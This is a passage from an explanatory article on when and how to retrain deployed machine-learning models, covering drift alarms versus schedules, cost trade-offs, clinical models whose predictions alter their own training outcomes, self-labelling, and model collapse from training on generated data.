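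The error-limit policy failed because it used up its refits too early. With short delays, it made an average of 11.7 refits before the change and none after it. Its accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7% with longer delays, because no refit could start until the previous one had finished, so false alarms wasted fewer refits. The statistical test, ADWIN, instead tended to miss gradual changes, because it looks for a contrast between older and newer errors and these changes rarely produced a sharp enough one.

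The error limit was a poor alarm, however. Dasari set it at 27% over the latest 200 predictions, when the usual error rate was about 24%. An error rate measured on 200 cases typically varies by 3 points by chance, so the limit was only about one standard error above normal. The usual control chart limit, three standard errors above normal, would have been about 33%. The streams also suited a schedule, because the change always began halfway through, when a schedule still had about half its refits left. The results are good evidence against retraining on a badly set alarm, but weaker evidence against alarms in general.

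*Confidence Is Not a Promise* also found no advantage for alarm-driven retraining over scheduled retraining, judged by a rule the researchers had fixed in advance. When drift made the model worse, the alarm-driven system reacted late and helped little. On streams without drift, it never retrained, whereas the scheduled system retrained three times. The alarm-driven system therefore saved resources on those streams when retraining required a meaningful amount of them.

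A drift alarm can also miss important changes. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) used an entropy-based measure of drift to decide when to retrain. On artificial data, this required 15% as many retrains as retraining at every step, with nearly equal average prediction losses (0.559 and 0.561). On heart recordings, it did substantially worse than constant retraining because the measure could respond too weakly or too late when the recordings belonging to each diagnosis changed.

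### Taking the cost into account

A drift alarm does not indicate how much an update would cost. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) minimize the sum of the cost of retraining and the cost of wrong predictions. They express the cost of retraining once as a fraction, $\alpha$, of the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong.

On Australian electricity prices, ADWIN retrained once on average whether the retraining cost $\alpha$ was 0.9 or 0.1. With perfect foresight, the best policy was never to retrain at the higher cost and to retrain an average of 5.6 times at the lower one. The method proposed in the study forecasts the accuracy of both the current model and models not yet trained, then retrains if that lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost. It averaged 0.1 retrains at the higher cost and 2.5 at the lower, and its total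 cost was lower than ADWIN's in both cases. It beat the other methods on six of the seven datasets, but an older cost-based method did slightly better on flight delays.

Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many retrains can be worthwhile over $T$ periods:

$$r\le T-\sqrt{\alpha/L}.$$

Here $L$ is the largest difference in error between models trained in successive periods and tested on the same data. With eight periods, an $\alpha$ of 0.9 and an $L$ of one percentage point, the limit is $8-\sqrt{90}$, which is below zero, so the operator should not retrain at all.

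Some businesses probably retrain too often. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten kinds of model on two large sets of retail sales, with schedules from continuous retraining to none. Less frequent retraining kept the forecasts accurate and cut computing costs. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports savings of up to 75% and more stable forecasts. Each of these models learns from thousands of products at once, so a change in one product's sales may matter little. Malware detectors may lose more accuracy when retrained less often.

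### A simple rule for the interval

A rough calculation can give an operator a starting point. Suppose each update costs $C$ and removes all the losses that ageing has caused, and that these losses then grow by $d$ dollars a month for every month since the update. After $t$ months the model is losing $dt$ dollars a month. Over an interval of $T$ months the losses add up to $dT^2/2$, so the average monthly cost, including the update, is

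$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{dT}{2}.$$

Longer intervals shrink the update cost per month but increase the losses. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{d}}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that an update costs 40,000 dollars and $d$ is 5,000 dollars. The best interval between updates is then $\sqrt{16}$, or four months, and the average cost is 20,000 dollars a month. If revalidation (testing each new version afresh) raises the cost of an update to 160,000 dollars, the best interval becomes eight months and the average cost 40,000 dollars a month. Testing that makes each update safer therefore also keeps an ageing model in use for longer.

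The estimates of $C$ and $d$ need not be exact. At the original 40,000 dollars, updating every six months instead of every four would cost only about 8% more.

The assumptions are a bigger worry. Losses may level off. If they stopped growing at 15,000 dollars a month, never updating would cost that much per month in the long run, which is less than any regular schedule would cost. Losses may also jump, as they could have in a hospital whose sepsis model failed during COVID-19, and a hospital should not then wait for the next scheduled update. Losses depend on which cases people submit as well as on the model's age. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) therefore defines "staleness cost", the cost of keeping an old model, by the model's performance on the predictions that users request.

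An update may also fail to restore the model fully, or may introduce errors, whose cost should be included in $C$. Some losses in performance are unacceptable however much money delaying the update saves. If a sepsis model must catch at least 85% of cases, the hospital has to act before the model falls below that level, even if the formula gives a later date.

The time needed to prepare an update also limits how often a model can be updated. In Dasari's simulations, a refit took 520 steps to reach users, but the most frequent schedule called for one every 500 steps. Every other refit had to be skipped, so only about 10 of the 20 scheduled refits happened.

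### A national kidney injury model

In medicine, one comparison on real patient records favoured monitoring. *Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) compared strategies for updating a model used in American Veterans Affairs hospitals. The model predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart. The researchers tested the strategies on records of 90,295 procedures from the six years after the model's development.

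Without updates, the model predicted a third more injuries than occurred (an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.75). Annual retraining, which updated the model five times, brought the ratio to 0.94. A third strategy used monitoring to decide when to update the model and what type of update to make. It retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, bringing the ratio to 1.01. Monitoring may have done better here partly because this strategy could choose a smaller update, whereas Dasari's alarms could only trigger a full refit.

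The correction changed the judgement on the hospitals. The original model made most of the 18 regions look better than expected. After either kind of updating, 16 regions performed as expected and two were doing increasingly badly.

This result also depends on updating the model nationally. If every region recalibrated it to its own patients, the ratio would return to about 1 everywhere, and a region with worsening care would look normal. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend central maintenance for models that compare hospitals, but more local maintenance for models that guide individual patients' treatment.

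The study tested one model on past records, so nobody had to keep the monitoring running or get three updates approved in working hospitals.

### How often hospitals update

Saelmans and colleagues searched three databases for articles from 2010 to January 2024 about clinical models already in use. They included models that predict whether a future event will happen and excluded diagnostic models. Of 1,872 articles, 37 qualified, describing 56 models. Only seven of the models (13%) had been updated. Four updates were recalibrations, two were the deletions mentioned above, and the reviewers could not determine the type of the seventh. Only one report gave the time from development to update, which was two years.

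The seven models came from four of the 37 articles, so few teams had reported an update. The true share may be higher, because an article about a model's launch cannot describe later updates, and 32 of the 37 articles date from 2020 or after. It could also be lower if hospitals that publish their work maintain their models better than others do. A single reviewer extracted the data, and the search may have missed some relevant articles because terminology was inconsistent.

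Many of these teams may not have known whether their models needed an update, since the developers had checked calibration for only 18 of the 56 models.

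## Retraining on outcomes the model has influenced

Retraining on recent cases works only if their outcomes accurately reflect what the model should predict. When people act on the predictions, they change those outcomes. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to have a cardiac arrest, and 60 of them would have one without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the arrests, so 30 patients still have one. The model's measured precision is now 30%, down from 60% in testing, although it identifies high-risk patients as well as before.

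A model retrained on these records would estimate these patients' risk at 30%. If staff treat only patients whose predicted risk is 40% or more, they will stop treating this group, and the next 100 such patients will have 60 arrests again. Nobody can correct the records by reading them, because they do not show which 30 patients the treatment saved.

### Victims of their own success

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that a prognostic model, which predicts a patient's future health, will appear to degrade faster when the model and the treatment work better. A hospital deploys such a model so that staff will act differently. If their actions improve outcomes, they also weaken the link between the model's inputs and those outcomes.

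A very effective treatment could even reverse the ranking. Suppose 5% of the unflagged patients have a cardiac arrest. If treatment prevented 95% of the arrests among the 100 flagged patients, only three of those patients would have one, a rate of 3%. A model retrained on these records would rank the sickest patients as safer than everyone else.

Lenert and colleagues conclude that refitting may not be the best response to such a decline. They recommend building the interventions into the model and continuing to monitor it closely. Their argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on how often alerts change what staff do. If doctors had already been treating all 100 patients before launch, the original training data would also have shown a risk of 30%, and retraining would change nothing.

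### Simulating prevented deaths

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the effect using records of 130,000 patients from two American hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive care records into ten periods of equal length. They trained a model on one period to predict death, then simulated its use in the next. Among the flagged patients who died, they changed a chosen share of the records to survival, as if the alerts had saved them. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

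The researchers set the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths. When alerts saved only 5% of correctly flagged patients, the model had an AUC of 0.74 after one round of retraining, compared with 0.82 for a model retrained on unaltered records. Its specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44, which means 657 false alerts among 900 survivors instead of 504. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as expected from the cardiac arrest example. Most of the damage occurred in the first one or two rounds of retraining.

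These losses are surprisingly large for so few altered labels. If 100 of 1,000 patients died, the model would flag 90 of them, and saving 5% of those would change four or five records. The simulation also turned 1% of correctly unflagged survivors into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had rated them safe, which would change about four more. Results from a single round were also erratic. The model without contamination had a specificity of 0.44 in that round but averaged 0.60 over all rounds, so the averages are a better guide. Average specificity still fell clearly, to 0.48 when alerts saved 5% of correctly flagged patients and to 0.41 when they saved half.

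A hospital's use of one model can also distort the data it later uses to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a new model to predict death. When use of the kidney model prevented 5% of the injuries it correctly predicted, 18 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data became survivals, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. At 50%, 185 deaths became survivals and specificity fell to 0.54, although AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

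The finished study, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, also found that two models in use at the same time reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, which can make the other model's prediction out of date.

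### Evidence from working health systems

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) measured part of this process at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Since October 2020, a model called CHARTwatch has predicted which patients on the hospital's medical wards will deteriorate. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. An alert that a clinician already expected or disagrees with is less likely to change the outcome.

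They then simulated retraining with a range of success rates. In the setting closest to what they had observed, alerts prevented about 10% of the events that the model correctly predicted. They concluded that contamination would change CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the losses would add up over time.

This is far milder than the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, in which alerts saved half as many patients and one retraining lowered the AUC by nearly 10%. The studies used different patients and outcomes, so a hospital would do better to measure its own rate than to use either figure. The Toronto study also simulated the retraining, but its result suggests that contamination need not rule out retraining. If AUC fell by 0.01 at each annual retraining, the model would lose 0.05 in five years, whereas Kopanitsa's sepsis model lost that much in less than two years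 without retraining.

Scotland had to deal with this problem when replacing the third version of SPARRA, a national score that estimates a person's risk of emergency admission to hospital. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see its scores while researchers were preparing the fourth version. If a doctor acted on a high score and kept a patient out of hospital, the records would show a high-risk patient with a good outcome.

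Replacing the old score could then remove the protection that produced those good outcomes. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) showed mathematically that "naive updating", which ignores the old score's influence, produces a miscalibrated model. They also showed that performance can get worse even as the fitting methods improve. This is plausible because the closer a model fits the records, the more closely it reproduces the old score's effects.

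Published measurements from working hospitals still appear scarce. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, an August 2026 review by Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, explains the problem with a hypothetical sepsis model.

### When a wrong prediction comes true

Contamination can also make a model overestimate risk. Suppose an intensive care model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. Doctors who trust it may switch from trying to cure the patient to easing their symptoms, and the patient may then die. The recorded death matches the prediction, and a model retrained on it will flag more patients like this one.

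Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10% of whom died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the patient's record to a death. In many of the experiments, the model initially flagged 20% of survivors, or about 180 of every 1,000 patients, compared with about 100 who really died. If clinicians always trusted the model, most recorded deaths would come from its false predictions. Its measured precision would still be perfect, because every flagged patient would be recorded as having died.

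Without this feedback, random forests updated each year did much better than one trained only on the earliest records, but the feedback reversed that result. Monitoring could easily miss the problem. In a simulation with logistic regression, AUC stayed steady because the model still ranked patients in much the same order. But the altered records contained more deaths, which moved the model's threshold, so it flagged more and more patients who survived.

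Contamination can also make the usual response to drift, refitting on recent data, a poor choice. An earlier study of intensive care data found that refitting on the latest year worked best after a hospital changed its records system. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, the same approach was one of the worst ways to update because it discarded the clean older cases. An operator therefore has to judge whether outdated or contaminated records are the greater threat.

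Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, named this process error amplification and tested what makes it worse. Neural networks with several layers degraded more than logistic regression when the initial false-positive rate was 20%, because they could fit the false labels more closely. A threshold with a 9% false-positive rate produced better models in the long run than the threshold with the best F1 score, which had a rate of 19%. Frequent updates did extra damage only if the developer discarded older data.

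These are worst-case results because they assume that staff follow every prediction and that every mistake comes true. In the 2020 simulations, false positives rose more slowly when clinicians trusted the model only part of the time. A hospital can't measure the real effect with a silent trial, in which the model runs but clinicians don't see its predictions, because hidden predictions can't influence anyone. Some evidence comes from outside medicine. Adam and colleagues cite Malik (2020), who found that price estimates on Zillow, an American property website, amplified errors in house prices, particularly by inflating prices after an overestimate.

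In the same hospital, a model can prevent some events and cause others through self-fulfilling predictions. The total number of recorded events may then barely change, even as the records of individual patients become less and less reliable.

### Better AUC, worse care

Most hospitals treat the patients at highest risk, but some treatments go to patients with the best prospects because they are scarce or hard to endure. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a model can harm patients while its AUC rises when treatment is allocated the second way.

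Their example is radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital that has treated everyone decides to spare some patients the side effects, so it uses a model to predict who is likely to live at least six months and treats only them. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited most.

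Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. If patients with fast-growing tumours stop receiving radiotherapy after the model's launch, 20 more of them die within six months. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because the gap in survival between the two groups widens from 30 to 50 percentage points.

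The meaning of a change in AUC therefore depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the possibilities for a simple case with one yes-or-no input and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Patients treated after launch | Patients treated before launch | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk | None | Harm | Benefit |
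| Those at high risk | All | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at low risk | None | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at low risk | All | Harm | Benefit |

Good calibration does not show that a model benefits patients either. In the same simple case, a model that is well calibrated both before launch and while doctors are using it has not changed patients' outcomes, so it is useless for deciding on treatment. An operator who retrains or recalibrates whenever accuracy falls could remove a model that is helping patients and keep one that is harming them. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table cannot replace a comparison of patients' actual outcomes.

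### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term performative prediction for a prediction that can influence the outcome it is meant to predict. They studied what happens when a developer keeps refitting a model on data that its previous version helped produce. The process has reached a stable point when refitting returns the same model.

Return to the patients with a 60% risk of cardiac arrest, which treatment halves. Suppose that doctors respond gradually, treating 60% of these patients if the model puts their risk at 60%, 40% if it puts it at 40%, and so on. If $q_t$ is the current prediction, the share of patients who have an arrest, and therefore the next prediction, is

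$$q_{t+1}=0.6(1-0.5q_t)=0.6-0.3q_t.$$

The predictions start at 60%, then go to 42%, 47% and 46%, where they stay. They settle because changing the prediction by 10 points changes the outcome by only 3, so each round shrinks the remaining error. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain mathematical conditions on the model, repeated retraining settles if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough.

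If doctors instead treat everyone with a predicted risk of 40% or more and nobody below that, the predictions keep alternating between 60% and 30%, and doctors treat the group only every other round. Retraining on the old and new cases together makes the swings smaller, but the prediction then stays around 40% and the group still goes untreated in about one round out of three.

A stable point may also be worse for patients than the starting point. In the gradual example, the original model predicted 60 arrests per 100 patients, and 42 occurred. Once retraining reaches the stable point, the model predicts 46 and 46 occur. Its calibration is now perfect, but its lower predictions lead doctors to treat fewer people, and four more patients per 100 have an arrest.

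Retraining is more dangerous when a low predicted chance of survival leads doctors to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts that the patient has a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient does not get ECMO and dies. Retraining on such deaths lowers the predicted survival of similar patients further, so they remain excluded. Even if ECMO improved enough to save many of them, the hospital could not learn this from its own records, because none of these patients would have received it.

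### Outcomes hidden by the model's decisions

The hospital in that example still learns whether each patient survived, but a bank does not learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid a loan. It can therefore retrain its model only on the applicants it approves.

This lets the bank correct the model after wrongly accepting a group of applicants, but not after wrongly refusing one. Suppose it refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%. If the model predicts a 5% risk for self-employed applicants when the true risk is 15%, the bank lends to them, sees the defaults and can correct the estimate. If the model predicts 15% when the true risk is 8%, the bank refuses them all and never sees evidence that the estimate was too high. Retraining every month would not fix this, however many loans the bank made to other people.

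Exceptions can make the data more misleading. A loan officer may approve a few self-employed applicants because of information the model lacks, such as a long history with the branch. If these borrowers repay unusually well, a model retrained on them will underestimate the risk of the self-employed applicants the bank refused.

Crime records can have a similar gap, because police find more crime where they look for it. Adam and colleagues describe a proof by Ensign and colleagues (2018) that if a police force assigns patrols according to the crimes its officers discover, an area with a slightly higher crime rate than another will eventually receive all the patrols. The force will then no longer discover crimes elsewhere.

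### A model's guesses used as labels

When labels are slow or expensive to get, a developer can let the deployed model label new cases and then retrain it on those labels. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (Ingram, 2020) tested a method that selects which predictions to use as labels and tries to correct wrong ones. Models that updated themselves generally did better on new data than models that did not.

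Self-labelling is riskier when new cases differ from old ones in ways that cause the model to mislabel them. Suppose 100 apps from a new malware family appear and a detector recognises only 30. It labels the other 70 benign, so most of the examples of that family used to train its next version are mislabelled. Because these errors are all in the same direction, they don't partly cancel out as random errors would.

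DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, updates itself using labels it generates, which avoids the cost of getting new ones. Kan and colleagues (2021) removed sources of bias from its original evaluation and found that its performance quickly degraded because of flaws in how it made and used these labels. They still considered self-labelling promising if a detector uses only high-quality labels. Generative models can also degrade when they are retrained on their own output.

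Once a model's wrong predictions have been used as labels, software has trouble finding them. Adam and colleagues tested three methods for spotting wrong labels on an income dataset and a credit-risk dataset. On the income data, the methods found randomly placed errors more easily than the model's own errors. On the credit data, none did better than chance at finding the model's own errors. Self-labelling is therefore most useful when new cases resemble old ones. Concept drift makes it least reliable at the time a detector most needs new labels.

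### Recording or discarding affected cases

A hospital can record whether staff acted on each alert and give that information to the retrained model, or it can leave the affected patients out of the training data. Vaid and colleagues tested both methods. In the intensive care simulation, the methods mostly restored a measure combining precision and sensitivity, but they did not restore specificity. In the kidney model simulation, they made no noticeable difference when alerts prevented a large share of deaths.

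Recording takes staff time, and clinicians may resent software that logs how they respond to each alert. Even with recording, if staff treat all 100 patients at risk of cardiac arrest, there will be no untreated patients for comparison, so the records won't show what would have happened without treatment.

Discarding patients from the retraining data takes no staff time but can create a new bias. Colacci and colleagues tested removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have saved them, and concluded that this may help. In the cardiac arrest example, however, it would leave 30 flagged patients, all of whom had an arrest. Combining them with 100 similar patients from before launch, 60 of whom had an arrest, would give an estimated risk of 69% instead of 60%.

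In simulations where wrong predictions came true, Adam and colleagues found that removing every flagged patient from the retraining data worked best. This avoids the bias of keeping only the flagged patients who had an event, but the model then learns nothing new about the patients it rates as most at risk. If a new drug or a new strain of infection changed their prognosis, the retrained model would not reflect the change.

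### Modelling the effect of treatment

A developer can instead predict what would happen with and without treatment. If a hospital knows that treatment prevents half of cardiac arrests, it can divide the observed risk of 30% by 0.5 to get the untreated risk of 60%. The result depends heavily on the estimated effect of treatment. The hospital would calculate an untreated risk of 45% if it wrongly believed that treatment prevented a third of arrests, or 90% if it believed two-thirds.

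A randomised trial gives the most reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, although the hospital's patients may differ from those in the trial. Estimating the effect from ordinary records is harder because doctors tend to treat sicker patients, who may have worse outcomes than untreated patients even when treatment helps. Correcting for this requires records of everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes, including impressions the doctors may never have written down. An error in the estimate could direct treatment away from the people who would benefit.

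Lenert and colleagues favour modelling interventions together with outcomes. Adam and colleagues are more sceptical, calling some of Liley and colleagues' proposed solutions impractical because they require such a model. The approach is most realistic for one well-studied treatment, because an alert that leads different doctors to order tests, change drugs or move the patient has no single effect to estimate.

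### Random holdouts

A holdout group provides the missing comparison directly. The hospital hides the alert for a random sample of flagged patients, who receive the usual care, and retrains the model on their outcomes. Doctors may still notice that some of these patients are ill and treat them, so their outcomes reflect the risk without the alert rather than the risk without any treatment. Knowing the risk without the alert helps a hospital decide whether the alert is worthwhile.

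Hiding alerts can cause serious harm. Suppose the hospital flags 1,000 patients a year, hides 100 of the alerts, and none of those 100 patients gets the treatment. About 60 of them would have a cardiac arrest instead of 30. The hospital would learn their risk without treatment with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Hiding only 25 alerts would lead to seven or eight extra arrests, but the standard error would double to about 10 points. If conditions keep changing, the hospital has to keep hiding alerts to get current data.

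A holdout is easiest to justify ethically at launch, when nobody knows whether the alerts help and some may cause harm by prompting needless treatment. It is much harder to justify after a trial has shown a benefit. The hospital could then hide alerts only for patients just above the threshold, for whom the benefit is least certain, but it would learn little about patients at higher risk.

Adam and colleagues object to randomisation because clinicians may lose trust in a model that treats two similar patients differently. Hiding alerts on whole wards would avoid some of this inconsistency. But patients on the same ward tend to resemble one another, so the hospital would need more patients to get an estimate as precise as one from randomising patients individually.

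For a bank, a holdout means lending to a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse. With 200 such loans, it could distinguish a default risk of 8% from one of 15% fairly reliably. If the true risk were 15% and each default cost 5,000 dollars, the bank would lose about 150,000 dollars on defaults, before counting interest from the borrowers who repaid. Around 30 borrowers would also end up with debts they could not pay, though applicants may welcome the chance of a loan.

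### Independent labels

When an expert can check the true outcome, the operator can have one label cases without seeing the model's answer. A radiologist can read a sample of X-rays this way, and a security analyst can examine apps that a detector classified as benign. The main drawback is the time this takes experts. Patients may also have to accept that more people will see their records.

Checking only some of the labels can still help. Adam and colleagues compared two models that began with about the same number of false labels. One wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, but half of the resulting false labels, chosen at random, were corrected. The other wrongly flagged 10% and had no corrections. The model with corrections degraded less. Raising the threshold removes only borderline mistakes, whereas random checks also catch some that the model made with high confidence.

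The expert has to be independent of the model, because a doctor who has already seen a prediction may be influenced by it. Adam and colleagues therefore suggest recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see the prediction, but only for a random sample of patients, to avoid disrupting the clinicians' work. The hospital can then leave out cases with unreliable predictions when it retrains the model.

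Independent labels can correct a wrong diagnosis or a missed malicious app, but they can't show what would have happened without an intervention. No expert can look at the 70 treated patients who had no cardiac arrest and say which 30 would have had one without treatment. To estimate their untreated risk, the hospital needs a comparison group or a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect.

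## Retraining on machine-generated or tampered data

Retraining data can misrepresent the world even when nobody has acted on a prediction, because a machine may have generated some of it or someone may have altered it to make the retrained model fail. For example, when doctors use software to draft consultation notes, they add machine-written text to the hospital's archive, and the hospital may later retrain other models on that archive.

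A generative model produces new text, images or other data resembling its training data. If developers train each new model on the output of the previous one, the quality or diversity of the output can fall with each generation. Researchers call this model collapse, although they disagree about how large the loss must be to count as collapse.

### The simplest case

Suppose a researcher draws 100 values from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and fits a new bell curve to them by estimating their mean and variance. The researcher then draws 100 values from the fitted curve, discards the old ones, fits again and keeps going. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which is the one that makes the sample most probable, is

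$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

On average this is slightly too small, because $\bar x$ is the mean of this particular sample, and the values lie closer to it than to the true mean $\mu$. In exact terms,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2-n(\bar x-\mu)^2.$$

The first term on the right averages $n\sigma^2$. The second averages $\sigma^2$, because the mean of $n$ values has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Dividing the difference by $n$ gives

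$$\mathrm{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)\sigma^2.$$

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives the same factor, $1-1/n$, for a first fit to real data. Each later round multiplies the expected variance by this factor again, leaving a share of $(1-1/n)^t$ after $t$ rounds. With $n = 100$, 37% is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

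Extreme values disappear first. About one value in 370 from the original curve lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has shrunk to 37%, fewer than one in a million lie that far from the mean. A few unusually wide runs raise the 37% average, and a typical run would have only about 13% of its variance left.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the shrinkage on average. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that, even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 if the sample size is fixed. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting variance, so most runs shrink towards zero while a few with very large variance keep the average up. The estimated mean also moves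 randomly from round to round, and after 100 rounds with 100 values each, its average squared error is as large as the original variance.

Bigger samples slow collapse. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) shows that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the researcher keeps the old data. If the sample started at 100 data points and doubled every round, the expected variance would never fall below about 98% of the original.

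The same thing can happen to a rare subject in a collection of text. Say one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each generation consists of 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them mentions it is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. If none does, even a model that reproduces its training documents perfectly can't bring the disease back.

Shumailov and colleagues explain that real models add two more errors to this sampling error. The model may be too simple to represent the data, or the training procedure may favour some patterns over others. Collecting more data doesn't remove either error.

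### Language models fine-tuned on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model continue each block with 64 more, and trained the next model on the continuations. Each generated dataset was as large as the original, and they ran every experiment five times.

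The researchers evaluated the models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Models trained only on generated text still learned some of the task but did worse than that first model. In a second experiment, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly.

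The published examples look far worse than these scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more of the text that was likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers penalised repetition, perplexity doubled.

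Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that perplexity in an earlier version of this experiment rose, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. By that measure, the models had become clearly worse but not useless. The researchers generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which should make rare phrases disappear sooner. But every generation started from passages of real Wikipedia text, which probably kept the output closer to the original than it would have been in a loop with no real text.

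### Keeping the old data

Few developers throw away all their data before training a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested both replacing the old data with each model generation's output and adding that output to the old data. They trained four small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose with every generation when they replaced the data, but stayed the same or fell when they let it accumulate.

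The researchers also tested whether accumulation helped only because it gives later models more data. They trained each model on a dataset as large as the accumulated one, but made up entirely of fresh output from the previous model. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

Linear regression illustrates the difference between replacing old data and accumulating it. Every generation adds some sampling error. If new data replace the old, each generation adds as much as the first, so the error after ten generations is ten times the error after one. If data accumulate, generation $i$ contributes only $1/i$ of the pool, and because the error is squared, it adds at most about $1/i^2$ as much as the first. The sum $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ never exceeds 1.65. If the datasets keep growing but are wholly synthetic, the terms are $1/i$ instead, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

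| Error as a multiple of the first model's | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 10 | 100 |
| Replace with ever larger synthetic datasets | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulate (upper limit) | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Several groups, including Kazdan and colleagues (2025), have since found that error stays bounded under accumulation in other mathematical models. But a bound on error doesn't guarantee that every feature of the data survives. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried accumulation on a generator of face images, its error still rose slowly. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but lost glasses and accessories. The paper also cites an experiment by Martínez and colleagues, who used another kind of image model and a much smaller dataset and found that quality fell quickly despite accumulation.

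The "real" data in the language experiment were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experiment is a fair test of whether small models drift from their starting data, but it can't show how well accumulation preserves the variety of human writing.

### How much real data is enough

Accumulation alone stops the error from growing without limit. To bring it down, new real data have to keep arriving. Turgeman and Tirer worked out how much, for a bell curve fitted to a growing pool in which nobody can tell real values from generated ones. Let $r_t$ be the real share of the batch that arrives in round $t$, $b_t$ the size of the batch and $N_t$ the size of the pool once the batch is in it. The fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when

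$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,\frac{b_t}{N_t}=\infty.$$

Each term is the fraction of the pool that is newly arrived real data. With batches of equal size, $b_t/N_t$ falls roughly like $1/t$, and $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without bound, so any fixed real share is enough, even 1%. The share can also shrink towards zero if it does so very slowly, like $1/\ln t$. If it falls like $1/\sqrt t$, the sum is finite and some error remains permanently.

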